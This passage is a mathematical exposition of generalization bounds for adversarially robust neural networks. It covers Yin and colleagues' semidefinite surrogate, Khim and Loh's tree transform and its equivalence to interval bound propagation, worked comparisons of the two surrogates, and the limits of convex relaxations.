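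Rad_S(penalties) = (1/n) · E_σ[ sup over f of pen(f) · Σᵢσᵢ ] ≤ ( sup over f of pen(f) ) · E|Σᵢσᵢ| / n

The mean of (Σσᵢ)² is n, so the mean of |Σσᵢ| is at most √n, and the last factor is at most 1/√n. The class of penalties is as simple as a class of constants, however complicated the semidefinite program is.

It remains to see how large the penalty can get. By Hölder's inequality, ⟨Q, P⟩ is at most the sum of the absolute entries of Q times the largest absolute entry of P. The entries of P are inner products of vectors of length at most 1, so none exceeds 1. The block Wᵀdiag(v) appears twice in Q and contributes 2Σ|vⱼWⱼᵢ|, summed over all hidden units j and inputs i. The block Wᵀv also appears twice. Its entries are sums of the same products vⱼWⱼᵢ, so by the triangle inequality it contributes no more than the other block did. Altogether,

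⟨Q(wₖ, W₁), P⟩ ≤ 4 · Σ |wₖⱼ| · |(W₁)ⱼᵢ| ≤ 4b₁b₂

since no single entry of wₖ can exceed b₂. Hence pen(f) ≤ (ε/2) · 4b₁b₂ = 2εb₁b₂, and the complexity of the penalties is at most 2εb₁b₂/√n.

The misprint does not affect this calculation. The printed matrix sums the products vⱼWⱼᵢ over inputs instead of hidden units, but the triangle inequality gives the same upper bound for both. Correcting the matrix can change pen(f), and therefore the training term T, but not A, B or C.

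The penalty is never negative, because P = 0 is always allowed. When Σσᵢ is negative, the supremum is therefore at most zero, so only positive sums contribute to the upper bound. This halves the mean and gives B as stated. Without the halving, the theorem would contain 4εb₁b₂/(γ√n), because the standard bound doubles the complexity.

### When the dimension drops out

The input dimension d appears explicitly in the theorem only inside a logarithm. Yin and colleagues conclude that limiting the ℓ1 norm of the first layer may improve robust generalization. By contrast, they prove that if only the product of the layers' spectral norms is limited, to at most r, the adversarial Rademacher complexity of the class is at least a constant times r(‖X‖_F/n + ε√(d/n)).

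A bound with no explicit dimension dependence can still depend on dimension through b₁, which limits a sum over all m × d entries of the first layer. For example, if a first layer for MNIST has 500 hidden units, 784 inputs and independent Gaussian weights with standard deviation 1/28, a common scale at the start of training, its spectral norm is about 1.8 but its entrywise ℓ1 norm is about 11,000. At this scaling the ℓ1 norm grows in proportion to m√d, so b₁ must grow at the same rate for the class to contain such networks. This brings back the √d and adds a factor for the width that the spectral norm would not have. The dependence on dimension disappears only if the total weight stays fixed as the inputs get larger, for instance because each hidden unit is connected to a limited number of pixels.

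The attack term also doesn't depend on using the ℓ1 norm. The proof uses b₁b₂ only to cap pen(f), and any cap fixed in advance would work. If every network in the class has pen(f) ≤ p, the same steps give B = p/(γ√n). With 50,000 examples, a cap of 10γ adds only 0.045 to the bound. But a network whose penalty is 10γ needs margins above 11γ on most training images before the training term T is small. For this surrogate, the penalty, including any slack from the relaxation, can therefore increase the bound much more through T than through B.

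### The experiments

Yin and colleagues tested their ideas on MNIST, beginning with linear classifiers. They used only 1,000 randomly drawn training images so that the generalization gap would be easy to see, and minimized the robust training risk plus λ‖W‖₁. They repeated this ten times with fresh samples for each pair of ε and λ. The robust generalization gap shrank as λ grew, consistent with the linear theory.

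They then set λ = 0 and varied the dimension, and the gap grew with the dimension. The original images have 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. For a version with 196 pixels, they replaced each 2 × 2 patch with one pixel whose value was the square root of the sum of the four squared values. For a version with 3,136 pixels, they replaced each pixel of value a with a 2 × 2 patch of pixels of value a/2. Both changes preserve the Euclidean length of every image.

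This result is less independent than it looks because of how the larger images were constructed. Each pixel is half as bright as before, which would not happen with a higher-resolution camera, but the attack can still change it by up to ε. A linear classifier that spreads its weight evenly over each patch has exactly the same worst-case margins as the corresponding classifier on the original images under an attack of size 2ε, and spreading the weight unevenly never improves the margin. Going from 784 to 3,136 pixels therefore amounts to doubling the size of the attack.

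The last experiment used the whole MNIST training set and a network with two convolutional and two fully connected layers. Yin and colleagues trained the network against PGD with an ℓ1 penalty on the weights and measured its error under PGD on the training and test sets. The gap between the two errors under this one attack fell as λ rose. They did not compute the SDP surrogate, which doesn't apply to a network of that depth, so the experiment tests neither the surrogate nor Theorem 8. It supports the looser idea that small ℓ1 norms go with smaller robust generalization gaps. However, a strong penalty can close the gap by raising the training error, so a smaller gap alone does not show that the network became more robust on new images.

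## How does the tree transform handle deeper networks?

The semidefinite surrogate covers only one hidden layer because its derivation needs an explicit formula for the gradient. Khim and Loh's tree transform avoids gradients. It moves the minimum over the adversary's inputs down through the network, one layer at a time, until it reaches the first layer, where the problem is linear and has a known exact solution. The transform works at any depth, for any ℓp attack and for any nondecreasing activation function. The generalization bound also requires that the activation's slope never exceed 1 and that its value at zero be zero. ReLU and tanh meet all three conditions, but the sigmoid fails the last because it equals ½ at zero. The networks have no bias terms.

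As with linear classifiers, let the label y be +1 or −1 and let the network produce a single score f(x), whose sign is the predicted class. The loss must decrease as y·f(x) grows, which holds for the ramp loss, the hinge loss and cross-entropy. Maximizing the loss over the ball then means minimizing y·f(x′), as it did for the margin. For y = +1, this means finding the smallest value of f in the ball, and for y = −1, the largest.

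### Moving the minimum through one layer

Write the score as a weighted sum over the units of the last hidden layer, f(x) = Σⱼ vⱼ · ρ(gⱼ(x)), where gⱼ(x) is the input to unit j. Khim and Loh's Lemma 8, stated here for the minimum, gives

min over x′ of Σⱼ vⱼ · ρ(gⱼ(x′)) ≥ Σⱼ min over x′ of vⱼ · ρ(gⱼ(x′))

The adversary must choose one input for all the terms on the left, but may choose a different input for each unit on the right. This freedom can only help the adversary, so the right side is at most as large as the left.

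The second half of the lemma moves each minimum inside the activation function. Since ρ never decreases, a unit with positive weight vⱼ contributes least when gⱼ is smallest, and a unit with negative weight contributes least when gⱼ is largest:

min of vⱼ · ρ(gⱼ) = vⱼ · ρ(min gⱼ) if vⱼ > 0, and vⱼ · ρ(max gⱼ) if vⱼ < 0

This part loses nothing. All the slack of the tree transform comes from letting the adversary use separate inputs.

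Each gⱼ is a weighted sum over the units one layer further down, so the lemma applies again. Every unit in that layer then gets a separate perturbation for each unit above it. After L − 1 applications only the first layer remains, where ⟨wⱼ, x′⟩ ranges from ⟨wⱼ, x⟩ − ε‖wⱼ‖_q to ⟨wⱼ, x⟩ + ε‖wⱼ‖_q. Here wⱼ is row j of W₁, and q is the dual exponent of the attack norm (q = 1 for an ℓ∞ attack).

To know whether a given path ends in a minus or a plus, follow it down from the output. With y = +1 the adversary wants a low score at the top. A positive weight passes this wish on unchanged, and a negative weight reverses it. The first-layer unit at the bottom therefore goes down if the product of the weights along the path is positive, and up if it is negative. With y = −1 everything is reversed. For a network with two hidden layers, where uₖⱼ is the weight from first-layer unit j to second-layer unit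 k and vₖ is the output weight of unit k, the result is

Tf(x, y) = Σₖ vₖ · ρ( Σⱼ uₖⱼ · ρ( ⟨wⱼ, x⟩ − y · sgn(vₖuₖⱼ) · ε‖wⱼ‖_q ) )

Deeper networks have more nested sums, and the sign is that of the product of all weights above the first layer. (Khim and Loh's Definition 3 labels the paths inconsistently, and its sign formula contains a weight matrix that the network does not have. The proof of their Proposition 3 uses consistent labels, and the formula here follows the proof.)

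y·Tf(x, y) is at most the smallest y·f(x′) for x′ in the ball, so ℓ(Tf(x, y), y) is a surrogate adversarial loss. T is called the tree transform because the network becomes a tree if you draw each path from the input to the output separately, with its own perturbed copy of the input at the bottom.

### A network worked by hand

Consider two inputs, two hidden layers of two units each, and one output:

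h₁ = ρ(x₁ + x₂), h₂ = ρ(x₁ − x₂)

k₁ = ρ(2h₁ + h₂), k₂ = ρ(h₁ − h₂)

f = k₁ − k₂

Let x = (2, 1) and y = +1, and suppose an ℓ∞ adversary has ε = 0.1. At x, the first layer gives h₁ = 3 and h₂ = 1, the second gives k₁ = 7 and k₂ = 2, and the score is 5.

All four units stay active throughout this ball, so the network is linear there and f(x′) = 3x₁′ − x₂′. The worst input is (1.9, 1.1), with a score of 4.6.

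Applying the lemma once gives k₁ and k₂ separate perturbations. The smallest k₁ is 6.6, at x′ = (1.9, 0.9). The largest k₂ is 2.2, which requires x₂′ = 1.1. These perturbations use different values of x₂′, so the bound drops to 6.6 − 2.2 = 4.4.

The second application gives each of the four paths a perturbation. Both rows of W₁ have an ℓ1 norm of 2, so every shift is 0.2 in size:

| Path | Weights above the first layer | Sign of product | First-layer value |
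|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ → k₁ → f | 2, 1 | + | 3 − 0.2 = 2.8 |
| h₂ → k₁ → f | 1, 1 | + | 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 |
| h₁ → k₂ → f | 1, −1 | − | 3 + 0.2 = 3.2 |
| h₂ → k₂ → f | −1, −1 | + | 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 |

With these values, k₁ = 2 × 2.8 + 0.8 = 6.4 and k₂ = 3.2 − 0.8 = 2.4, so Tf(x, +1) = 4.0. The adversary can lower the score by 0.4, while the transform allows for a drop of 1.0. The transform uses h₁ = 2.8 to compute k₁ and h₁ = 3.2 to compute k₂, but no single input can produce both values. Tf(x, +1) is still positive, which proves that no attack of this size changes the predicted class.

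### One perturbation per path is too many

Khim and Loh count one perturbation for every path. If the hidden layers have m₁, …, m_{L−1} units, each evaluation of the transform requires m₁ × … × m_{L−1} perturbations. The small network above has four. With three hidden layers of 500 units each, the number is 125 million per training example. They call this much computation prohibitive for large networks and limit minimizing the surrogate training risk to small ones.

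They also suggest ways to reduce the computation, such as fixing the signs of a layer's weights in advance and replacing the norms ‖wⱼ‖_q with a common upper bound, so that the size of the shift is the same for every unit. In their example, every matrix except the last has nonnegative entries, and the last hidden layer has two units, one with a positive and one with a negative output weight. Two different perturbations are then enough, and the rest of the computation is ordinary matrix multiplication. They acknowledge that a network restricted in this way may be less accurate.

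But no restriction is necessary. The shift at the bottom of a path is −y · (sign) · ε‖wⱼ‖_q. For a given first-layer unit and label, the path affects this shift only through the sign, which has two possible values. So the 125 million perturbations produce at most two different values at each first-layer unit, one low and one high.

The same holds further up. Take any unit and multiply together the weights on the way from it to the output. If this product times y is positive, the transform uses the unit's low value, and otherwise its high value. Everything below the unit depends on the rest of the path only through this sign. Two numbers per unit are therefore enough in every layer. Let r be the list of norms ‖wⱼ‖_q, and split each matrix Wₖ into Wₖ⁺, which keeps the positive entries and has zeros elsewhere, and Wₖ⁻, which keeps the negative ones. Then

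low₁ = W₁x − εr

high₁ = W₁x + εr

and for k = 2, …, L

lowₖ = Wₖ⁺ ρ(lowₖ₋₁) + Wₖ⁻ ρ(highₖ₋₁)

highₖ = Wₖ⁺ ρ(highₖ₋₁) + Wₖ⁻ ρ(lowₖ₋₁)

At the output no weights remain above, so the sign is just y. This gives Tf(x, +1) = low_L and Tf(x, −1) = high_L.

In the example, the first layer has low values (2.8, 0.8) and high values (3.2, 1.2). In the second layer, k₁ runs from 2 × 2.8 + 0.8 = 6.4 to 2 × 3.2 + 1.2 = 7.6, and k₂ runs from 2.8 − 1.2 = 1.6 to 3.2 − 0.8 = 2.4. The output runs from 6.4 − 2.4 = 4.0 to 7.6 − 1.6 = 6.0. The lower end, 4.0, matches the value of Tf(x, +1) found by following the four paths. With three hidden layers of 500 units, the recursion computes 3,000 hidden values instead of 125 million perturbations.

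### The recursion is interval bound propagation

This recursion is the same as interval bound propagation (IBP), a standard method that Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) studied in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* as a way to train networks that a verifier can certify. IBP starts with the box of allowed inputs, in which coordinate i runs from xᵢ − ε to xᵢ + ε. For each layer, it computes the smallest and largest values that each unit can take when the units below vary freely within their own intervals. These ranges form a new box, which IBP uses as the input to the next layer.

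A weighted sum is smallest when each input with a positive weight is at the lower end of its interval and each input with a negative weight is at the upper end. The formula for lowₖ computes this minimum for each row of the matrix W. A nondecreasing activation function then maps the ends of each interval to the ends of the new one. *IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound* (2022) writes the lower bound in the same form, with bias terms added, and traces the underlying interval arithmetic to work by Sunaga in 1958.

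The first layers agree as well. If each input can move by up to ε, then ⟨wⱼ, x′⟩ can move by up to ε‖wⱼ‖₁. So for ℓ∞ attacks and a single output score, the tree transform and IBP give the same number for every network, every input and every ε. For other attack norms, the two computations differ only in the first layer. Under an ℓ2 attack, the tree transform shifts first-layer unit j by ε‖wⱼ‖₂. Enclosing the ℓ2 ball in a box and propagating the box would instead shift the unit by ε‖wⱼ‖₁, which is larger when wⱼ has more than one nonzero weight.

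An adversary with millions of separate perturbations gains no more than one limited to a box in each layer. The box already lets every unit move independently of its neighbours, and the worst end of each unit's interval can be chosen separately for each unit in the layer above, so extra copies of the input give the adversary no additional choices.

Gowal and colleagues also reduce the recursion from four matrix products per layer to two by describing each interval by its centre μ and radius s. A layer then maps the centre to Wμ and the radius to |W|s, where |W| contains the absolute values of the entries of W. They put the total computation at about two forward passes through the network. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) still uses this description. More precise methods that bound each unit by linear functions of the input can be far slower. According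 to *IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound*, they need the equivalent of a number of network evaluations proportional to the input dimension d for the same computation.

The equivalence removes the computational objection to the tree transform. It also means Khim and Loh's generalization bound, derived for a surrogate they considered impractical, applies to a loss that can be computed for large networks.

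### The complexity bound

The bound limits the size of the weights in three ways:

- In every layer k from 2 to L, the absolute values of the weights into any one unit add up to at most αₖ. This largest row sum is the operator norm ‖Wₖ‖_∞. Let A = α₂ × … × α_L.
- Every row of the first layer has Euclidean length at most c₂.
- Every row of the first layer has ℓq norm at most c_q.

If every training input has Euclidean length at most B, Khim and Loh's Lemma 2 gives

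Rad_S(TF) ≤ A · (c₂B + c_qε) · ( √(2(L − 1) ln 2) + 1 ) / √n

where TF is the class of transformed networks. (Khim and Loh use d for the number of hidden layers, which is L − 1 here.) Their statement uses a limit on the Frobenius norm of the first layer, the square root of the sum of all its squared entries, in place of c₂. The proof needs only the length of a single row. For a first layer with 500 rows of equal length, this makes the first term about 22 times smaller.

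The proof begins with a device from Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir (2017), in *Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks*. Ordinary peeling costs a factor of 2 per layer, because removing the activation function leaves an absolute value behind. Ten hidden layers then cost a factor of 1,024. Golowich and colleagues do the peeling inside an exponential. For any λ > 0, Jensen's inequality gives

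n · Rad_S(TF) ≤ (1/λ) · ln E_σ[ sup over f of exp( λ Σᵢ σᵢ Tf(xᵢ, yᵢ) ) ]

The factors of 2 now build up inside the logarithm, where L − 1 of them add only (L − 1) ln 2. With a good choice of λ, the final factor grows only with the square root of this term. For ten hidden layers, it is √(20 ln 2) + 1, or about 4.7.

**Peeling.** Suppose a layer computes Σₖ vⱼₖ · ρ(gⱼₖ(x)), and the absolute values of vⱼ₁, vⱼ₂, … add up to at most α. The double index on g allows for the tree, in which each unit j receives its own version of unit k below. For every positive, increasing and convex function G, Khim and Loh's Lemma 12 states that

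E sup maxⱼ G( Σᵢ σᵢ Σₖ vⱼₖ · ρ(gⱼₖ(xᵢ)) ) ≤ 2 · E sup maxⱼ,ₖ G( α · Σᵢ σᵢ gⱼₖ(xᵢ) )

The proof has three steps. First, a weighted sum is at most the sum of the absolute weights times the largest absolute term, so a maximum replaces the sum over k. Second, G(|z|) ≤ G(z) + G(−z), and both terms have the same upper bound because the random signs are symmetric, which gives the factor of 2. Third, contraction removes ρ. This step requires ρ(0) = 0 and a slope of at most 1.

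**The worst path.** After L − 1 rounds of peeling, the maxima from the separate layers combine into one maximum over all paths, and only the first layer remains:

n · Rad_S(TF) ≤ (1/λ) · ln( 2^(L−1) · E sup max over paths of exp( λA · [ ⟨wⱼ, Σᵢσᵢxᵢ⟩ − s · ε‖wⱼ‖_q · Σᵢσᵢyᵢ ] ) )

Here s is the sign of the product of the weights on the path.

By Cauchy–Schwarz, the inner product is at most c₂ · ‖Σᵢσᵢxᵢ‖₂. The attack term is at most c_qε · |Σᵢσᵢyᵢ|, whatever the sign s. Neither expression depends on the network or the path, so the supremum and the maximum disappear, and the number of paths does not enter the bound.

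**Concentration.** What remains is the exponential moment of

Z = A · ( c₂‖Σᵢσᵢxᵢ‖₂ + c_qε|Σᵢσᵢyᵢ| )

Put C = A(c₂B + c_qε). A sum of n vectors of length at most B with random signs has an average length of at most B√n, and |Σᵢσᵢyᵢ| is at most √n on average, so the mean of Z is at most C√n. Flipping a single sign changes Z by at most 2C. A standard inequality for functions of this kind then gives ln E exp(λ(Z − EZ)) ≤ λ²C²n/2. Altogether,

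n · Rad_S(TF) ≤ (L − 1) ln 2 / λ + λC²n/2 + C√n

The best λ makes the first two terms equal, and their sum is then C√n · √(2(L − 1) ln 2). Dividing by n gives the lemma.

### Why the attack adds so little

In the bound, ε appears only in the product c_qε/√n. The attack term is −s · ε‖wⱼ‖_q · Σᵢσᵢyᵢ, because on a given path the shift has the same size for every training example and depends on the example only through its label. The random signs σᵢ therefore mostly cancel in the sum, as they do for linear classifiers.

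The tree transform gives the adversary more freedom in each layer, but in return its effect on the first layer takes a form that the random signs can average out. The true adversarial loss doesn't have this form. If one peeled its layers while evaluating the network at its true worst inputs at every step, the attack term at the first layer would be Σᵢ σᵢ⟨wⱼ, xᵢ′(f) − xᵢ⟩, where each perturbation depends on both the example and the network. Nothing in the argument prevents these perturbations from correlating with the random signs. The only general limit on the sum is nε‖wⱼ‖_q, so after division by n, an attack term of order ε would remain however large the training set.

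The attack adds c_qε/(c₂B) times the ordinary complexity. Under an ℓ∞ attack this ratio is at most ε√d/B, the same as for a linear classifier and again about 6% on CIFAR-10. Khim and Loh's bound for linear classifiers contains ε/2 instead of ε because of the same halving as for the semidefinite penalty. In a network some path may have either sign, so the halving does not apply.

From such results Khim and Loh conclude that adversarial perturbations have a limited effect on generalization. This is right for the complexity term. But as with the semidefinite surrogate, the attack can cost much more through the surrogate training risk, where ε enters without any 1/√n. Each score can fall by as much as

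ε · maxⱼ‖wⱼ‖_q · ‖W₂‖_∞ × … × ‖W_L‖_∞

For the small network this limit is 0.1 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 1.2, and the actual drop from f to Tf was 1.0.

The product A can also make the bound large, because its factors are row sums, which grow with the width of the network unless training keeps them small. For a layer with 500 inputs and independent Gaussian weights of standard deviation 1/√500, a row sum is about 18, and each further such layer multiplies the bound by 18 again. The factor √(L − 1) therefore describes the dependence on depth only while A stays fixed. Golowich and colleagues note that their own bounds have the same limitation, since the product of the norms grows exponentially with depth if every layer has a Frobenius norm of at least 2. They also prove lower bounds showing that some product of norms across the layers is generally unavoidable.

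### The bound on the robust risk

For a loss between 0 and 1 that decreases in y·f(x) and whose slope never exceeds 1, Khim and Loh's Corollary 2 combines the lemma with the standard bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, every network in the class satisfies

R_rob(f) ≤ (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(Tf(xᵢ, yᵢ), yᵢ) + 2A(c₂B + c_qε) · ( √(2(L − 1) ln 2) + 1 ) / √n + 3 · √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) )

For the ramp loss, whose slope is 1/γ, contraction divides the middle term by γ.

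The published corollary begins with R_rob(f) = E[ℓ(Tf, z)], where z stands for the pair (x, y). The equals sign should be ≤, because the transform only bounds the worst score. If all data were copies of the point in the hand-worked example with γ = 5, the left side would be the adversarial loss, 1 − 4.6/5 = 0.08, and the right side would be the surrogate loss, 1 − 4.0/5 = 0.20. This does not affect the corollary's final bound, because its proof needs only the inequality. Xiao and colleagues restate the result with ≤.

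Khim and Loh give a second version for cross-entropy, in which the ordinary training loss appears in place of the surrogate training risk. Cross-entropy is a convex function of the score. Replacing f by Tf therefore raises the loss on an example by at most the change in the score times the slope of the loss at Tf. The training term becomes

(1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) + ε · maxⱼ‖wⱼ‖_q · ‖W₂‖_∞ × … × ‖W_L‖_∞ · (average slope at Tf)

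This is a regularized training objective whose penalty on the weights shrinks as the network becomes more robust. If y·Tf(x, y) is large on most examples, the slope of the loss there is close to zero, so the penalty adds little to the objective even when the weight norms are large.

The published version puts the full cross-entropy on the left-hand side, but the proof truncates the loss at 1, and the standard bound does not apply without that truncation. The corrected statement is still useful because the average truncated loss bounds the robust error rate from above. Khim and Loh define cross-entropy in bits, so it equals 1 at a score of zero, and the truncated loss is therefore 1 on every misclassified input.

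### Several classes and regression

With K classes, Khim and Loh apply the transform to each class's score separately, lowering the score of the correct class and raising all the others. The surrogate margin is the lower end of the correct class's interval minus the highest upper end among the other classes' intervals. Gowal and colleagues construct their worst-case scores the same way.

Treating the classes separately adds some slack even for linear classifiers, because the perturbation can then differ from one score to another. Gowal and colleagues avoid part of this slack by merging the last layer with the comparison between classes. Suppose the correct class has score 2h, a wrong class has score h, and h lies between 0.8 and 1.2. Bounding the scores separately guarantees a margin of only 2 × 0.8 − 1.2 = 0.4, but their difference is h, which is at least 0.8. Merging amounts to applying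 the two-class tree transform to the difference between two scores.

The generalization bound is looser for multi-class problems than for binary ones. For the ramp loss with K classes, the bound multiplies the complexity of the transformed scores by 8K/γ instead of 2/γ, so the complexity term is 40 times as large for ten classes as for two. The larger factor comes from the general multi-class theorem that Khim and Loh use, not from the attack. They suggest that a covering-number argument might remove the factor K, though with existing tools it would add terms that depend on depth.

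In regression the label is a number, and the loss |f(x) − y|ʳ falls and then rises as the prediction increases. Khim and Loh split it into one part for predictions that are too high and another for predictions that are too low, each of which is monotone. The surrogate then uses whichever end of the output interval is further from y. To keep the loss bounded, they cap the error at a fixed limit b. The factor in front of the complexity rises from 2 to 4r·bʳ⁻¹, which is 8b for squared error, and the confidence term is multiplied by bʳ.

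## Which surrogate is tighter, and how loose can they be?

Both surrogates apply to a network with one hidden layer under an ℓ∞ attack, so their guaranteed margins can be compared directly. Khim and Loh make this comparison in an appendix and correctly conclude that neither surrogate is always better, but only one of their two examples supports this conclusion.

### A network where the tree transform wins

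Their network, called Network A here, has three inputs, two hidden units and three classes:

h₁ = ρ(x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃), h₂ = ρ(10x₁ + 20x₂ + 30x₃)

scores: h₁ + h₂, −a(h₁ + h₂), −b(h₁ + h₂)

Take a = 0.5, b = 2, x = (1, 1, 1) and ε = 0.1, and let class 1 be correct. Then h₁ + h₂ = 66, the scores are 66, −33 and −132, and the margin is 99. The adversary's best move is to lower every input to 0.9, which reduces h₁ + h₂ to 59.4 and the margin to 1.5 × 59.4 = 89.1.

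The tree transform also gives 89.1. Every path into class 1 has positive weights, and every path into the other classes has a negative product, so the separate perturbations all point in the same direction and a single input can realize them.

For the SDP surrogate, Khim and Loh show that the semidefinite program has the value 264 for class 1, 264a for class 2 and 264b for class 3. The misprint in the matrix does not affect this result. With b = 2, the largest value is 528, so the penalty is 0.05 × 528 = 26.4 and the guaranteed margin is only 72.6.

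All of this loss comes from using one penalty for every pair of classes. The original pairwise penalty for classes 1 and 2 is (0.1/4) × 1.5 × 264 = 9.9, which would give the true worst-case margin of 89.1. But class 3 has the largest output weights, so it determines the penalty, even though its score is too low to affect the worst-case margin. Increasing b lowers that score further and leaves the true margin at 89.1, while the penalty grows as 13.2b. Above b = 7.5, the SDP surrogate no longer certifies the input.

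### The published converse fails, but another works

For the other direction, Khim and Loh keep the same network and set b = 0.6. The January 2019 version of their paper uses the class 3 penalty, 132bε, but at b = 0.6 the maximum over classes is the class 1 penalty, 132ε. At x = (1, 1, 1) and ε = 0.1, their formula gives a margin of 91.08, which isn't a valid lower bound because the adversary can reduce the margin to 89.1. The correct penalty gives 85.8, so the tree transform is still tighter. No other choice of a and b would reverse this, because the tree transform is exact on this network whenever ε is smaller than the inputs.

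A smaller network does show the converse. Network B has one input, two identical hidden units ρ(x), and two classes with output weights (1.1, −1) and (−1.1, 1). At x = 10 the scores are 1 and −1, so the margin is 2. With ε = 0.1, the adversary can lower the margin only to 1.98, by moving x to 9.9.

The tree transform uses x = 9.9 for the first hidden unit and x = 10.1 for the second, as if the adversary could move x down and up at once. The score of the correct class becomes 1.1 × 9.9 − 10.1 = 0.79 and the score of the other class is −0.79, so the guaranteed margin is 1.58. With the corrected matrix, the semidefinite program has the value 4.4 for both classes, so the penalty is 0.22 and the guaranteed margin is 1.78.

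| Network | Ordinary margin | True worst case | Tree transform | SDP surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, b = 2 | 99 | 89.1 | 89.1 | 72.6 |
| A, b = 0.6 | 99 | 89.1 | 89.1 | 85.8 |
| B | 2 | 1.98 | 1.58 | 1.78 |

The tree transform ignores the constraint that all hidden units receive the same input, while the semidefinite program ignores which units are active. In Network B, the margin is 2.2ρ(x) − 2ρ(x). The semidefinite program allows the adversary to switch off the second unit, which subtracts 0.1 × 2.2 = 0.22 from the margin. The tree transform adds the effects of both units, which subtracts 0.1 × (2.2 + 2) = 0.42.

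This suggests that which surrogate is tighter depends on which hidden units stay active or off throughout the ball. If every unit stays active, the tree transform lowers the margin by ε·Σⱼ|vⱼ|·‖wⱼ‖₁, where vⱼ is the difference between two classes' output weights. The pairwise semidefinite penalty never exceeds this sum, by the same Hölder argument that Yin and colleagues use to bound it. But the semidefinite penalty is the same for every input, whereas the tree transform correctly assigns no effect to a unit that is off throughout the ball. Relaxations in general rarely have a clear ranking. Of the four compared in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024), only one is strictly tighter than IBP.

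Neither surrogate has a worst-case guarantee on how loose it can be. Changing the output weights in Network B from 1.1 and 1 to 10.1 and 10 doesn't change the function it computes. The true worst-case margin is therefore still 1.98, but the SDP surrogate now gives −0.02 and the tree transform −2.02. The slack thus depends on both the function and how the weights encode it.

### Slack grows with width and depth

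For an ℓ∞ attack, the tree transform is the same as IBP, and Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, worked out how quickly IBP becomes loose. They start with networks that have no activation functions, where the exact output range has a formula. The half-widths of the ranges are the row sums of

ε·|W_L ⋯ W₁| (exact) and ε·|W_L| ⋯ |W₁| (IBP)

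In the exact formula, positive and negative paths can cancel before absolute values are taken. IBP takes absolute values first, so nothing cancels. Tightness is the ratio of the exact width to the IBP width, so it is 1 when IBP is exact.

For a two-layer network, IBP is exact on every box only if all paths between each input and output have weight products of the same sign. Network A meets this condition and Network B violates it. The condition is restrictive. If no weight is zero, only 19 of the 100 signs in a 10 × 10 product matrix can be chosen freely, and they determine the rest.

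Random weights are far from meeting it. Each entry of W₂W₁ is a sum of m terms, one per hidden unit. With random signs, the size of the sum is about √m, while the sum of the absolute values is about m. For independent Gaussian weights, Mao and colleagues calculate a tightness of about √(π/(2m)), or 0.056 for m = 500, so the IBP range is about 18 times too wide. Adding ReLUs increases the tightness by a factor of about √2.

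Tightness falls faster with depth than with width. For a linear network with L layers, it is at most the two-layer value raised to the power of L/2 rounded down. With six layers of width 500, this limit is about 0.0002, so the range is more than 5,000 times too wide. In experiments with randomly initialized ReLU networks, tightness also declines polynomially with width and exponentially with depth.

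Training against PGD hardly changes this. Mao and colleagues measured tightness for very small boxes around CIFAR-10 images. It was 0.007 for a four-layer convolutional network trained against PGD with ε = 8/255, and 0.977 for the same architecture trained on the IBP loss.

The semidefinite penalty should loosen less as the network gets wider, because it can account for cancellation between hidden units. In a network with 784 inputs, 500 hidden units with standard Gaussian weights, and output weights of ±1, the true effect of a small attack is ε times the ℓ1 norm of the gradient, or about 9,900ε. The tree transform gives about 156,000ε, 16 times the true effect. Bounding the semidefinite program by the spectral norm of its main block gives at most about 23,000ε for a pair of classes, or 2.3 times the true effect. This comparison holds only for random weights, and Raghunathan and colleagues'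 certificate was loose on a PGD-trained network.

### How far better relaxations can go

A more careful method than IBP keeps track of how each unit's output depends on its input. If the input z of a ReLU lies between l < 0 and u > 0, then

ρ(z) ≥ 0, ρ(z) ≥ z, ρ(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

These three inequalities describe a triangle, the smallest convex region that contains the graph of the ReLU on that interval. Imposing them on every unit turns the search for the smallest margin into a linear program. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) proved in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* that no method in a large family can give a tighter bound than this program, a limit they call the convex relaxation barrier. The family includes IBP, Kolter and Wong's linear programs, and methods that solve a dual problem.

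They then used more than 22 CPU-years of computation to measure how much the barrier matters in practice. It was a serious problem for some networks and a minor one for others. For an MNIST network with a single hidden layer of 500 units, trained against PGD with ε = 0.1, an exact solver stopped by a time limit placed the robust error between 14.4% and 30.8%. The optimal linear program could certify only that the error was at most 60.1%. Since IBP belongs to the family, the tree transform can't certify an error below 60.1% on this network either. On a network with two hidden layers of 100 units, trained with Kolter and Wong's method at the same ε, the exact error was 14.5% and the linear program certified 17.2%.

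The SDP surrogate lies outside this family and can give a tighter bound. In the triangle-graph example, the two hidden units for each edge have upper limits (1 + z)/2 and (1 − z)/2, which always add up to 1, so the optimal linear program gives 3 for the three edges. The semidefinite bound was 2.60, and the true maximum is 2. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) gets past the barrier another way, by treating each neuron's inputs jointly to tighten its relaxation. Its fast algorithm outperformed the best possible method within the original family.

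Rewriting Network B's weights changed the slack without changing the function. In *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023) studied whether every piecewise linear function has some encoding that a given relaxation can analyse exactly. For functions of one input, given a suitable network, IBP can be exact for every monotone function and the triangle relaxation for every convex one. Earlier work had shown that IBP can't be exact for |x|, whatever network computes it. The obvious encoding ρ(x) + ρ(−x) gives an upper limit of 2 on the interval from −1 to 1, where the true maximum is 1. Baader and colleagues also prove that no finite ReLU network computes even the two-input function max(x₁, x₂) in a form that any single-neuron relaxation, including the triangle, can analyse exactly.

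These results rule out exact bounds but allow very good ones. Earlier work by Baader and others proved that a ReLU network can closely approximate any continuous function on a bounded region, with IBP bounds accurate to within any chosen error. So the looseness of IBP on ordinary networks is due more to the weights that training finds than to a limit on which functions IBP can handle. The theorem doesn't provide a way to find better weights.

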